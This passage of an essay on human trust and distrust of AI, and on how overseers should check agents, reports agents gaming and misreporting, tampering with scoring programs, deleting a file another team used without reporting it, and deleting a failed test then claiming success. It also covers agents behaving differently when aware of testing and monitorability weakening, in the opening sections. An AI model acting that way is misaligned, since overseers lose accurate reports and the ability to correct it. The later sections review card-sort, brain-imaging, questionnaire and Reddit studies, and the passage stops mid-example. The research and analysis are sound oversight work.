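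The same problem arises in measurements of real agents. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, such as by tampering with the program that scores their work or crossing a boundary they should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent assigned to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

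Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged each model's cheating rate across them. The averages ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Suppose a check costs $1 per run and catches 80 percent of cheats. Checking is then worthwhile for an overseer if the average cheat by Gemini 3.8 Flash does more than about $2 of damage, or if the average cheat by GPT-6.2 Astra does more than about $156.

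That does not settle the matter in favour of leaving the best model alone. If 1 cheat in 32 did damage of 5,000, as a severe error does in the example, the average damage per cheat would be about 156 even if the other 31 did none. Gray Swan's score measures only how often a model cheats, so an overseer has to find out from another source how much damage each cheat does.

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, gives a rough idea of how much the damage from AI failures can vary. The project collected 3,607 public reports of misbehaving AI agents and used a language model to sort them by severity. It classed 40.7 percent as negligible, 38.1 percent as minor and 3.4 percent as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are probably more likely to post about a disaster than a small annoyance. The collection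 also omits sessions in which nothing went wrong, so it cannot show how often agents fail. It does suggest that the number of failures, without their severity, is a poor guide to how closely to monitor an agent.

An average across scenarios also hides where a model cheats. A model that always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4 percent, as does a model that cheats 4 percent of the time in all of them. An overseer could watch the first model on only one kind of job, but would have to watch the second on every kind. The ranking also depends on the hazard. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models, which cheated more than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models, were among the strongest at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

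The estimates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. For the same check as before, the minimum damage that makes checking worthwhile could therefore be anywhere from 16 to 104.

A system's test record may not carry over to an overseer's own work. Jacovi and colleagues point out that trust in a system's track record is trust in the evaluation behind it, so the cases in the evaluation need to resemble the ones the user will face. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how much a change of setting can matter, using experiments on 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94 percent of those that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat. A company that tested such an agent only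 by itself would have a good record for it, even though the agent would probably cheat in a team once it saw a teammate do so.

Vaid also gave agents a new problem with no earlier work from teammates to look at. Of the agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. This gives some support to distrust that spreads from one task to others, as Sitkin and Roth thought doubts about a person's values do. An overseer who catches an agent cheating on one job has a reason to look harder at its other jobs, even those where its record is clean.

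A system may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In 43 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural tests of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's reviewing system linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) objects that the company did not report whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, an overseer can't adjust the test results for this awareness.

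Finally, a record contains only the failures that someone noticed, and noticing them may be getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from its pre-release tests of models, that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2 percent of them. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then announced that it had converted the set. A developer who judged the agent's record by its own summaries would have counted that job as a success.

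The measured failure rate can depend on how hard people look. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on a set of cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1 percent of successful runs under ordinary instructions. One earlier audit found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs, and another in 3.4 percent of successful runs. The audits did not all count the same thing, which may explain part of the gap. AISI treats its own counts as lower bounds because the automated monitor may miss some cheating.

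A good record is therefore a risky reason to stop checking. Once the developer stops, the record will include only failures that people notice without checking. They will probably notice a deleted customer database within the hour, but they may never notice an altered billing record if its log entry is gone. Each month without a complaint will then make the agent look safer than it is.

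## Interviews and brain imaging on whether people trust and distrust at once

Using an AI agent while checking everything it does cannot show whether trust and distrust are separate, because a developer with only one attitude could sensibly do both. Researchers have looked for more direct evidence, though not among people overseeing AI. They have asked employees what they felt, scanned the brains of online buyers and collected shoppers' reasons for trusting or distrusting a store.

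### Sorting cards at two councils

Saunders and colleagues studied employees of two UK councils that had recently reorganised. One, which they call County, had made no compulsory redundancies and had kept its staff informed. The other, District, had made compulsory redundancies, and its senior managers acknowledged that they had told staff little. The researchers chose the pair because they expected more trust at County and more distrust at District.

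Each employee sorted 49 cards naming feelings such as "relieved" or "resentful". One card read "trusting" and another "distrustful". Twelve more named feelings and behaviour that the 1998 theory of Lewicki and colleagues associates with trust or distrust, and the other 35 helped to disguise the purpose. The researchers told employees only that they wanted to understand feelings about the reorganisation. Employees set aside the cards naming feelings they did not have, picked out the feelings they had strongly, and then chose the three strongest. They explained their choices in an interview of about an hour.

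The researchers began with 64 people but left out eight whose trust or distrust had several targets, such as a line manager and the whole organisation. The other 56 sorted the two main cards as follows.

| "Trusting" | "Distrustful" | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly | Not felt | 10 |
| To some extent | Not felt | 16 |
| Not felt | Not felt | 11 |
| Not felt | To some extent | 11 |
| Not felt | Strongly | 7 |
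| To some extent | To some extent | 1 |

Of the 56 employees, 27 felt some trust and 19 felt some distrust, but only one felt both, and nobody felt both strongly. If the two feelings were unrelated, about nine people should have had both by chance. Lewicki and colleagues had suspected that this combination was common, but it was not at these councils. Even if all eight of the excluded employees had felt both, the total would have been only nine out of 64.

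If distrust were simply a lack of trust, as Schoorman, Mayer and Davis hold, the eleven people who felt neither should have called themselves distrustful. Saunders and colleagues conclude that trust and distrust are separate but rarely occur together. However, their counts fit a single scale equally well if it has a neutral zone in the middle, like Ullmann-Margalit's. The eleven would be in that zone, people who felt only trust or only distrust would be on either side of it, and only the one person who felt both would be hard to place.

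That person was a manager at District. She thought the council had treated people fairly and kept redundancies to a minimum, but complained that information was sometimes "sat on". Saunders and colleagues point out that either side could use her as an example. She could be described as both trusting and distrusting the council's handling of one reorganisation, or as trusting how it handled job losses and distrusting how it communicated.

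The method may have made people who both trust and distrust look rarer than they are. "Trusting" and "distrustful" are opposites in ordinary English, so someone who has kept one card may feel inconsistent keeping the other. Employees much more often combined trust with feelings related to distrust, or distrust with feelings related to trust. Of the 18 who felt distrustful but not trusting, nine also felt hopeful and five felt confident. Of the 26 who felt trusting but not distrustful, ten felt sceptical and nine felt cynical, though none felt fearful.

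This is some evidence that the two-dimensional theory describes feelings better than it describes expectations. But a person's mixed feelings can be about different things. One distrustful manager was hopeful about the challenge of a new role but sceptical that the reorganisation would work. The sample also included only five senior managers, the group that Saunders and colleagues thought most likely, on the 1998 theory, to trust and distrust at once.

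### Whether vigilance belongs to distrust

The 1998 theory treats vigilance as a sign of high distrust. Yet Saunders and colleagues write that nine of the ten highly trusting employees also felt "vigilant" (their table lists eight). Two cards described watchfulness, and employees used them differently.

| Employees | Felt "vigilant" | Felt "wary and watchful" |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting only (26) | 20 (77%) | 10 (38%) |
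| Neither (11) | 6 (55%) | 6 (55%) |
| Distrustful only (18) | 10 (56%) | 15 (83%) |

The results for wariness fit the theory, and all seven of the strongly distrustful employees reported it. The results for vigilance did not fit, since it was if anything more common among trusting employees, although in groups this small that difference could easily be due to chance. The difference in wariness is much harder to attribute to chance.

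Part of the explanation may be that "vigilant" is a compliment at work. A professional at County who felt strongly vigilant saw vigilance as looking out for opportunities rather than "watching my own back", which is very different from checking someone's work for damage. A technician described something closer to what an overseer does: "I do trust, but I hold a little back just to make sure." Saunders and colleagues thought that vigilant employees wanted to be competent and dutiful, or to avoid being naive.

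People can have reasons to pay attention that do not depend on expecting harm. A night guard may walk round a warehouse every hour without suspecting anyone, because the job requires it and a missed fire would do great damage. If a colleague then warns that somebody has been stealing copper, the guard may become distrustful and start looking behind the copper reels, perhaps without making any more rounds. The guard's vigilance comes from the job and the stakes, and distrust changes where the guard looks.

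This evidence suggests that vigilance can accompany either trust or distrust, while wariness mainly accompanies distrust. If so, we can't infer that an overseer who checks everything distrusts the system, or that one who trusts it has stopped checking. It would also be possible to make overseers more vigilant without making them more suspicious. But the employees only reported feeling vigilant, and nobody measured whether they noticed more.

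### Scanning online buyers

The card sort could reveal only the combinations of trust and distrust that employees already had. In *What Does the Brain Tell Us About Trust and Distrust?*, Dimoka (2010) created the combinations using profiles of four invented sellers in an online marketplace. Each profile had a different combination of high or low trust and high or low distrust, so one seller gave buyers strong reasons to trust and to distrust.

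Fifteen people looked at the profiles during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a rough sign of where the brain is most active. On each trial, a profile appeared for three seconds, followed by a statement about that seller. One statement was that the seller would keep the buyer's best interests in mind, and another was that the seller was likely to do something harmful to the buyer. Five seconds later a seven-point scale appeared, and the person pressed a button to show how much they agreed or disagreed. The session lasted about 34 minutes.

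Dimoka linked trust to activity in the caudate nucleus, the putamen, the anterior paracingulate cortex and the orbitofrontal cortex, and distrust to activity in the amygdala and the insular cortex. Researchers associate the caudate with reward, the anterior paracingulate cortex with working out what other people are thinking, and the amygdala with fear.

Dimoka also examined price premiums, the extra amount that buyers will pay one seller over another, and reports in the abstract that trust and distrust had different effects. *What Neuroimaging Tells Us about Trust and Pricing*, an article by the sales-training company Richardson, quotes the more specific finding that brain activity linked to distrust predicted price premiums better than activity linked to trust.

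Dimoka concludes that the different regions and effects help explain why trust and distrust are distinct. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because different parts of the brain can register opposite ends of one scale. Temperature is a single scale, for example, but the skin has separate nerve endings for warmth and cold. A single scale can also explain the result for prices. If people dislike losing money more than they like gaining it, a move from neutral to suspicious will affect what they pay more than an equal move from neutral to trusting.

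The statements may also have produced some of the difference. Each trial covered either a good quality or a bad one. Thinking about a seller's kindness is a different task from thinking about fraud, and could involve different brain regions even in someone with a single overall opinion of the seller. Because no trial covered both, the scans could not show a buyer trusting and distrusting a seller at the same moment.

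The brain regions also don't belong exclusively to one attitude. Wardle, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2013), in *The Caudate Signals Bad Reputation during Trust Decisions*, linked the caudate, one of Dimoka's trust regions, to a partner's bad reputation. Kazinka, Kwashie and colleagues (2025), in *Twin differences in the Minnesota Trust Game relate to neural mechanisms*, linked the orbitofrontal cortex, another of Dimoka's trust regions, to suspicion.

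The game had two versions. In both, a player could take $10 for each side or let a partner decide. The partner could give each side $20 or choose an unequal split, which might leave the player with a loss. In one version the unequal split paid the partner $25, so a player had good reason to fear it. In the other it paid the partner only $15, so a partner would choose it only out of spite. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex varied with how often players in the second version refused to let the partner decide.

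Kazinka and colleagues argue that fear of a selfish partner and fear of a spiteful one are separate constructs, partly because earlier brain scans had linked them to different regions. If different regions were enough to establish separate constructs, distrust would also have to be split in two. In *Are there neural gender differences in online trust?*, Riedl, Hubert and Kenning (2010) found that most of the brain areas encoding trustworthiness differed between women and men, but few people would conclude from this that trust is a different attitude in women than in men.

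The statistics also give reason for caution, because Dimoka studied only fifteen people and used a lenient threshold that did not correct for the number of places tested in the brain. Testing only regions chosen in advance reduces the risk of chance findings but does not remove it. Kazinka and colleagues used a stricter, corrected threshold for their whole-brain analysis.

In Dimoka's larger questionnaire sample of 177, agreement with a typical trust statement had a correlation of about −0.7 with distrust, so each accounted for roughly half of the variation in the other. Some of this correlation probably comes from the wording. One trust statement was that the seller would keep the buyer's best interests in mind, and one distrust statement was that the buyer doubted the seller would act in those interests. A buyer with no opinion of the seller could agree with the second statement without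 expecting any harm.

### Whether trust and distrust have different causes

If trust and distrust are separate, some things should affect one and not the other. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Antecedents of Chinese Consumers’ Trust and Distrust*, asked Chinese students to write about a time they had trusted a physical store and a time they had distrusted one. The researchers sorted the reasons in 219 pairs of stories into categories. Fourteen categories appeared in both kinds of story, 23 only in stories of trust and three only in stories of distrust. They concluded that the causes of trust and distrust overlap very little.

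That conclusion depends on counting a category mentioned once the same as one mentioned 40 times. When categories are weighted by how often students mentioned them, the 14 shared ones account for about 70 percent of the reasons for trust and 89 percent of the reasons for distrust. Students mentioned 15 of the 23 trust-only categories three times or fewer each, so the absence of those 15 from the distrust stories may mean little. The categories also separate some reasons that belong together. Good value for money is counted as a cause of trust only, and unreasonable label prices as a cause of distrust only, although both are about price.

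Shoppers still cited the shared categories at very different rates for trust and distrust. A store's integrity made up 36 percent of the reasons for distrust, in stories of cheating and broken promises, but only 5 percent of the reasons for trust. After-sales service and likeable salespeople each made up 16 percent of the reasons for trust, but 9 and 6 percent, respectively, of the reasons for distrust. It seems shoppers take honesty for granted until a store cheats them, while pleasant service can win their trust.

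Interviews at the two councils similarly suggested that employees' distrust often followed incidents of injustice or dishonesty, while a lack of trust seemed to reflect poor leadership, although Saunders and colleagues found exceptions. This fits Sitkin and Roth's distinction between values and competence, but Zhao and colleagues cite studies with conflicting findings on whether competence does more to build trust or to prevent distrust.

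The students always wrote about trust first, so some may have looked for a different kind of reason when they wrote about distrust. Most importantly, the two stories could be about different stores. The results therefore show what tends to make stores trusted or distrusted, but not whether a shopper has both attitudes towards one store. A single scale with a neutral zone could also explain the uneven causes, as it could for Ou and Sia's websites.

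A later imaging study illustrates the difference between failing to build trust and arousing suspicion. In *Consumer Processing of Online Trust Signals*, Casado-Aranda, Dimoka and Sánchez-Fernández scanned 29 people as they viewed products with an independent seal of approval, a customer rating or the seller's own assurances. The seller's assurances earned less trust than the seals but did not activate brain areas linked to negative feelings. Customer ratings activated areas linked to ambiguity and risk. Inferring feelings from brain activity is open to the same objections as before, but it is plausible that a company whose assurances don't convince users has a different problem from one whose users suspect it of hiding something.

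### From colleagues and sellers to AI

People may treat a machine much as they treat a person but think about it differently. In *Trusting Humans and Avatars*, Riedl, Mohr and colleagues (2011) had people play an investment game with human partners and with avatars, computer characters with human-like faces. Players trusted humans and avatars to a similar degree and learned similarly which partners were trustworthy. But the brain network for working out others' thoughts was more active when the partner was human.

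The difference may be greater for distrust. Riedl and colleagues describe an experiment by Sanfey and colleagues (2003) in which partners offered players a share of $10. Players rejected offers of $1 or $2 more often when they came from a human than from a computer. The insula, one of the two regions that Dimoka linked to distrust, also reacted more strongly to unfair offers from humans. Kazinka and colleagues cite earlier work in which players' beliefs about spite did not predict how they played against a random, nonhuman partner.

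So the part of distrust that concerns malice may be weak or absent when people deal with simple machines. We cannot tell from these experiments whether overseers suspect an AI agent of bad intentions or only expect it to cause damage, because an agent that explains its actions in sentences, and sometimes misreports them, is unlike both a random device and an avatar with a face.

The councils' figures are also a poor guide to how many overseers both trust and distrust an AI. The employees were judging managers who could make them redundant, over months of upheaval. A developer supervising an agent can shut it down, and if the agent leaks an address, the harm falls mainly on a customer. The developer also judges the agent's actions one at a time and has a chance to stop each, so it may be easier to trust the agent's skill while being wary of its next command than to both trust and distrust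 an employer.

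## Questionnaires and text analysis on trust and distrust in AI

Researchers mostly study trust in AI with questionnaires, and few ask about distrust. Scharowski and Perrig (2023), in *Distrust in (X)AI*, searched a large library of computing papers for work on AI and found 280 hits for "trust" and six for "distrust". Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite a 2022 review by Ueno and colleagues, which found that only 6 percent of papers on human-AI interaction measured and reported distrust. In the other 94 percent, researchers could not have identified people who had both high trust and high distrust.

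### How factor analysis counts attitudes

Because attitudes can't be observed directly, researchers ask people how far they agree with statements such as "the AI is reliable", and assume that an underlying attitude causes the answers. They then use factor analysis to look for a small number of attitudes, called factors, that would explain why some answers are correlated.

Suppose 1,000 developers rate how reliable, dependable, deceptive and harmful a coding agent is, and each answer has a correlation of 0.8 or −0.8 with the attitude behind it. Multiplying these figures gives the correlation between two answers that share an attitude, so "reliable" and "dependable" should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If trust and distrust are opposite ends of one attitude, "reliable" and "deceptive" should correlate at −0.64. If they are two attitudes with a correlation of −0.5, those two answers should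 correlate half as strongly, at −0.32.

The one-factor model is therefore the two-factor model with the correlation between trust and distrust fixed at −1. A better fit with two factors is evidence that trust and distrust are not exact opposites, but it does not show that they are unrelated.

In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers choose a model in advance and compare the correlations it predicts with the ones they observe. Three common measures describe the mismatch:

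- SRMR is the typical gap between a predicted and an observed correlation.
- CFI compares the model with a baseline in which no answer is related to any other. A CFI of .90 means that the model removes 90 percent of the baseline's mismatch.
- RMSEA adjusts the mismatch for the complexity of the model, so that extra factors do not improve the score unless they explain enough.

A good model has a high CFI and a low SRMR and RMSEA.

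### A scale built as one dimension

The most widely used trust questionnaire in AI research predates modern AI. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) developed it for the US Air Force in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, and Jian, Bisantz and Drury published it in a journal in 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 to 7. Seven statements are favourable, such as "I am confident in the system", and five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive".

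A conference paper from the same university, *Towards an empirically determined scale of trust in computerized systems*, had criticised earlier questionnaires for failing to distinguish trust from distrust. Yet Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust were opposite ends of one dimension, because ratings of the two correlated at −.95 to −.96.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. According to expert reviewers for George Mason University's database of human-robot interaction scales (2025), the scale's developers tested single words and did not report how they turned the words into statements. Ratings of words can show that people who link a word with trust rarely link it with distrust, but not whether someone can trust and distrust the same machine. The reviewers also called the method for choosing the number of factors non-standard.

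Spain, Bustamante and Bliss (2008), in *Towards an empirically developed scale for system trust*, tested the questionnaire on automation and found two factors, one for trust and one for distrust. In 2023 Perrig and colleagues also found two factors with an AI that estimated property values, but the AI always performed well, so participants had little reason to distrust it. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues reported in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that the questionnaire's ratings are skewed towards the positive end, so it may overstate trust in the systems it measures.

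Researchers still score the questionnaire in two ways. Some average the answers to the favourable and unfavourable statements separately. Others reverse the unfavourable answers, so that a 6 becomes a 2, and average all 12 into one trust score. The second method barely distinguishes a developer who answers 6 to every statement, and scores 4.3, from one who has no opinion, answers 4 to every statement and scores 4.0.

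### A good video and a bad one

Scharowski and colleagues ran the largest test of the questionnaire on AI. They showed 1,485 adults in the United States two videos each, one of a chatbot and one of an automated car. One of the two systems, chosen at random, behaved well and the other behaved badly.

The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, for example that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, while the bad one answered that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The good car drove safely through a city. The bad car approached a crossing and, in a staged scene, seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. After each video, people responded to the 12 statements, with "AI" in place of "system", and reported their feelings and how risky the scene had seemed.

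Scharowski and colleagues set limits for an acceptable fit and compared the two models.

| Measure | Limit | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | At least .95 | .887 | .952 |
| SRMR | At most .08 | .085 | .051 |
| RMSEA | Below .06 | .157 | .103 |

The one-factor model failed on all three measures because a single attitude has to explain both the favourable and the unfavourable answers, which leaves much of the agreement among the unfavourable ones unexplained. Based on the published results, the one-factor model predicts a correlation of about .28 between the first two unfavourable statements, that the AI is deceptive and that it behaves in an underhanded way. The two-factor model predicts about .50.

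Scharowski and colleagues recommend that researchers always report trust and distrust separately. This is sensible because readers can combine the two scores later but can't recover them from an average. It is less clear whether people have two separate attitudes, and the average ratings suggest they don't.

| Video | Trust (1–7) | Distrust (1–7) | Risk (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good chatbot | 4.57 | 2.31 | 8 |
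| Bad chatbot | 2.00 | 4.81 | 46 |
| Good car | 4.10 | 2.90 | 39 |
| Bad car | 2.06 | 4.95 | 89 |

Trust was 2.57 points lower and distrust 2.50 points higher for the bad chatbots than for the good ones. For the bad cars, trust was 2.04 points lower and distrust 2.05 points higher than for the good ones. Trust and distrust added up to between 6.8 and 7.0 for every video. On average, ratings changed almost exactly as they would if trust and distrust were opposite ends of a single scale.

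People perceived the bad car as almost twice as risky as the bad chatbot but distrusted it only slightly more. This supports Mayer and colleagues' view that risk is separate from trust, and suggests that it is also separate from distrust. An overseer might watch the car more closely than the chatbot without distrusting it more.

### How far apart trust and distrust were

Across all the responses, trust and distrust correlated at −.70, about the same as Dimoka found among online buyers. Random error in people's answers weakens the measured correlation, and the usual correction for it gives about −.77. Trust and distrust are therefore separable in these data, but far from independent.

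The correlation of −.70 also covers both people who saw a good system and people who saw a bad one. Much of it reflects the bad videos lowering trust and raising distrust. The published averages and spreads imply a correlation of only about −.46 among people who watched the same video. At −.46, each attitude accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other, compared with about half at −.70.

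This weaker correlation is more relevant to the dispute over dimensions, which concerns people judging the same system at the same time. It is also more compatible with the two-dimensional model than −.70 is. But part of the drop comes from the scale. Trust in the bad systems averaged about 2 when the lowest possible score was 1, and scores bunched near the end of a scale vary little, which limits how strongly they can correlate with anything else.

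The correlations of trust and distrust with feelings were also not symmetrical. If distrust were only the opposite of trust, it should correlate with each feeling as strongly as trust does, but with the opposite sign.

| | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings | .41 | −.17 |
| Negative feelings | −.32 | .46 |

Trust was mainly associated with the presence of positive feelings, and distrust mainly with the presence of negative ones. Lewicki and colleagues' 1998 theory predicts this, because it puts hope and confidence on the trust scale and fear on the distrust scale. A longer version of the paper mentions that the positive feelings included being alert, which is similar to the vigilance felt by the trusting council employees.

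A single attitude could also produce all four correlations in the table, because some people give high ratings to whatever a questionnaire asks, and this habit pushes every correlation upwards. Suppose the true correlations of positive feelings with trust and distrust were equal and opposite, at .29 and −.29. If the habit added .12 to each, researchers would observe .41 and −.17, as in the table. If the true correlations of negative feelings with distrust and trust were .39 and −.39, and the habit added .07 to each, researchers would observe .46 and −.32.

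### Whether the wording created the second factor

Two factors describe the answers better than one, but still not well. The two-factor model's RMSEA of .103 is well above the limit of .06 that Scharowski and colleagues chose. Ratings of some statements may be correlated for reasons unrelated to trust or distrust. For instance, "dependable" and "reliable" are close to synonyms, so people will tend to give them the same rating whatever they think of the AI.

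A more serious problem is that every trust statement is favourable and every distrust statement is unfavourable. Questionnaires that mix favourable and unfavourable statements can produce two factors even when they measure one thing. Scharowski and Perrig describe several ways this happens.

Some people stop reading carefully after the first few statements and keep ticking the same number. Someone who ticks 6 all the way down will seem to have both high trust and high distrust. Schmitt and Stuits showed in 1985 that careless answers from just 10 percent of respondents can distort the factors. Other people read carefully but have no strong view, and mildly agree with both a statement and its opposite. Still others understand a word differently from the researchers who chose it.

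Carelessness probably does not fully explain the video results. Scharowski and colleagues included two questions that told people which answer to give, and they dropped only 15 of their 1,500 recruits for any reason. But those checks do not detect people who agree with everything out of politeness or indifference.

A popular questionnaire on how easy software is to use also split into a favourable and an unfavourable factor. Lewis and Sauro recommended in 2017 that researchers keep treating it as one scale, since no theory gave them a reason to think that ease and difficulty were separate. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that wording could explain their result too, but argue that trust is different because a theory separates it from distrust.

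That reply is only partly convincing. The theory is a good reason to take the second factor seriously and keep measuring it. But the theory is itself in dispute, and if researchers use it to decide whether the second factor reflects a real attitude or an accident of wording, the factor can't count as independent evidence for the theory.

Adding the statements "The AI is unreliable" and "The AI is honest" to the list could help to show whether wording is responsible. If it is, "unreliable" should group with "deceptive", because both are unfavourable, and "honest" with "reliable". If people instead have separate attitudes to competence and honesty, "unreliable" should group with "reliable" and "honest" with "deceptive", with opposite signs within each pair.

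Each AI in the experiment's videos was plainly good or plainly bad, so nobody saw one that gave strong reasons for both trust and distrust. A fairer test would also show, for example, a chatbot that answers 19 hard questions well and then invents a source for the twentieth.

Scharowski and colleagues describe a person with high trust and high distrust, who trusts a chatbot to write poems but not to supply scientific references. This example involves two different tasks, so it is open to the same objection as Lewicki's examples about spouses. The participants also only watched, so none of them had work that the AI could ruin or a chance to check anything it did.

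### Six kinds of user

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, asked people about AI they already used. They collected 63 statements from earlier questionnaires, including the one by Jian and colleagues, and added nine of their own after interviews and group discussions. They tested these statements on 1,546 people in China and the United States, cut the list to 22, and tested the resulting Human-AI Trust Scale on another 1,426 people.

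The statements formed four factors. Affective trust covers closeness ("AI is my close friend"), and competence trust covers performance. The third factor combines benevolence and integrity, such as confidence that the AI would not pass on a secret. The fourth is called perceived risk but mostly measures distrust, because four of its five statements come from the unfavourable half of Jian and colleagues' questionnaire and describe the AI as deceptive, underhanded, suspect or harmful.

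The four-factor model fitted well, with a CFI of .956 and an RMSEA of .055. The distrust factor may still reflect wording, since it again contains all of the unfavourable statements and no others. Grammatical negation can't be the cause, because four of the five benevolence and integrity statements contain the word "not" yet did not group with distrust.

Sun and colleagues conclude that trust and distrust are distinct, but the same method also divided trust into three parts. One of these, competence trust, is about as closely related to distrust as to the other two parts. Ignoring the sign, its correlation was .60 with perceived risk (the distrust factor), .59 with affective trust, and .66 with benevolence and integrity. The other two parts correlated less strongly with perceived risk, at .27 for affective trust and .46 for benevolence and integrity. If a separate factor were enough to establish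 a separate attitude, users would have four attitudes to AI. The number of factors also depends partly on which statements the researchers include, so adding more might produce a fifth.

They also report that people who trust strangers tend to have more affective and competence trust in AI, but don't tend to perceive less risk from it. The two-dimensional model depends on differences of this kind, but this one is small, because trust in strangers correlated at only .12 with overall trust in AI.

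Sun and colleagues' most useful result comes from latent profile analysis, which groups people whose scores on the four factors form a similar pattern. They settled on six groups.

| Group | Share of users | Trust | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-spectrum low-risk trusters | 53.7% | High | Low |
| Moderate trusters | 24.7% | Moderate | Moderate |
| Uncertain distrusters | 7.4% | Moderate for competence, otherwise low | Low |
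| Rational trusters | 6.0% | High, but without closeness | Low |
| Full-spectrum distrusters | 4.6% | Low | High |
| Full-spectrum high-risk trusters | 3.7% | High | High |

The last group, of about 53 people, had the disputed combination of high trust and high distrust. It was the smallest of the six, but a similar group appeared in the first sample of 1,546.

The combination of high trust and high perceived risk looks less rare as a share of the people who perceived high risk. Only 8.3 percent of users were in the two high-risk groups, and nearly half of them also had high trust. At the two councils, by contrast, only one of the 19 employees who felt distrustful also felt trusting. The survey excluded people who had never used generative AI, and many people with high distrust and low trust have presumably avoided it. Overseers often can't avoid a system, since their employer may choose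 it for them.

These 53 people may not be careful overseers. They agreed that AI is reliable, a close friend and deceptive, but people who agree with every statement would give the same answers. They were also more likely than moderate trusters to use AI often for emotional support. Sun and colleagues suggest that such users may value an AI companion's comfort while suspecting commercial motives behind it, which is plausible, but the survey had no question about this. The questions were also about AI in general, so someone who trusts it with a recipe and fears it in a hospital could score high on both trust and distrust without having mixed feelings about any single task.

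### What people write on Reddit

Questionnaires present people with words such as "deceptive" that they might never have thought of themselves. Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025), in *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, avoided this problem by studying what people wrote unprompted. They collected 230,576 posts about generative AI from 39 Reddit forums, dating from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to June 2025.

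Five paid readers labelled each of 2,690 posts as expressing trust, distrust, both or neither. The researchers kept the 2,227 posts on which at least three readers agreed and used some of them to compare language models. They then used the best one, GPT-5.1, to label the whole collection.

| Label | Posts labelled by people | All posts, labelled by GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 812 (36%) | 71,431 (31%) |
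| Distrust | 979 (44%) | 60,668 (26%) |
| Both | 67 (3%) | 2,962 (1%) |
| Neither | 369 (17%) | 95,513 (41%) |

The large "neither" group counts against a single scale only if that scale has no neutral zone. Many of those posts only shared news, and a person can have a firm opinion of an AI without expressing it in every post.

The 1 percent for "both" is almost certainly too low. In a test against the human labels, GPT-5.1 found only 15 percent of the posts that expressed both attitudes, and it was wrong about half of the posts it labeled "both". Correcting for these errors would raise the share to about 4 percent, but that estimate is very rough because the test included only about 13 such posts. The human labels probably miss some mixed posts too, because readers are likely to disagree most about them and Pessianzadeh and colleagues discarded the 463 posts without a majority label.

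Much of what the study counted as distrust was also milder than an expectation of harm. One example is a complaint that GPT-4 had become slow and kept returning errors. The models that sorted the reasons, including GPT-5.1, labeled 88 percent of the posts expressing distrust as citing unreliability and 66 percent as citing incompetence, but only 16 percent as citing malevolence. On Hardin's view, doubts about competence are only a lack of trust. If he is right, many of these posts belong at the low end of the trust scale, and the share expressing distrust in the stricter sense is well below 26 percent.

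The larger limitation is that Pessianzadeh and colleagues counted posts rather than people. People usually post about one experience, soon after it happens. A developer might praise an agent on Monday for repairing a test and complain on Friday that it deleted a folder. The study would count one post as trust and one as distrust, even if the developer had felt both all week.

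## Experiments that tell people to distrust AI advice

Questionnaires record what people think of an AI system, but not whether distrustful people catch more of its mistakes. To test that, researchers can warn some people to distrust the AI's advice and not others, give everyone the same mixture of right and wrong advice, and count what each group rejects. People who reject more wrong advice may have become better at spotting it, or they may just be rejecting more advice of both kinds.

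### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which grew partly out of work on how radar operators tell aircraft from noise, separates these two possibilities. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using it to study overseers, whose job can also involve picking out a few wrong outputs from many right ones.

Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 recommendations from an AI system, 10 of which are wrong. The officer's suspicion averages 0 for correct recommendations and 1 for wrong ones, and it varies around each average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A correct recommendation about an odd applicant can therefore seem more suspicious than a wrong one about an ordinary applicant.

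Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, which here is 1. The criterion is the level of suspicion above which the officer rejects a recommendation. If the criterion is 1.5, the officer rejects the 31 percent of wrong recommendations that fall more than half a standard deviation above their average, and the 7 percent of right ones that fall more than 1.5 standard deviations above theirs.

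Now the bank tells its staff to be more careful, and the officer lowers the threshold to 0.5. The table shows the effect of this change and the effect of keeping the old threshold but doubling the sensitivity.

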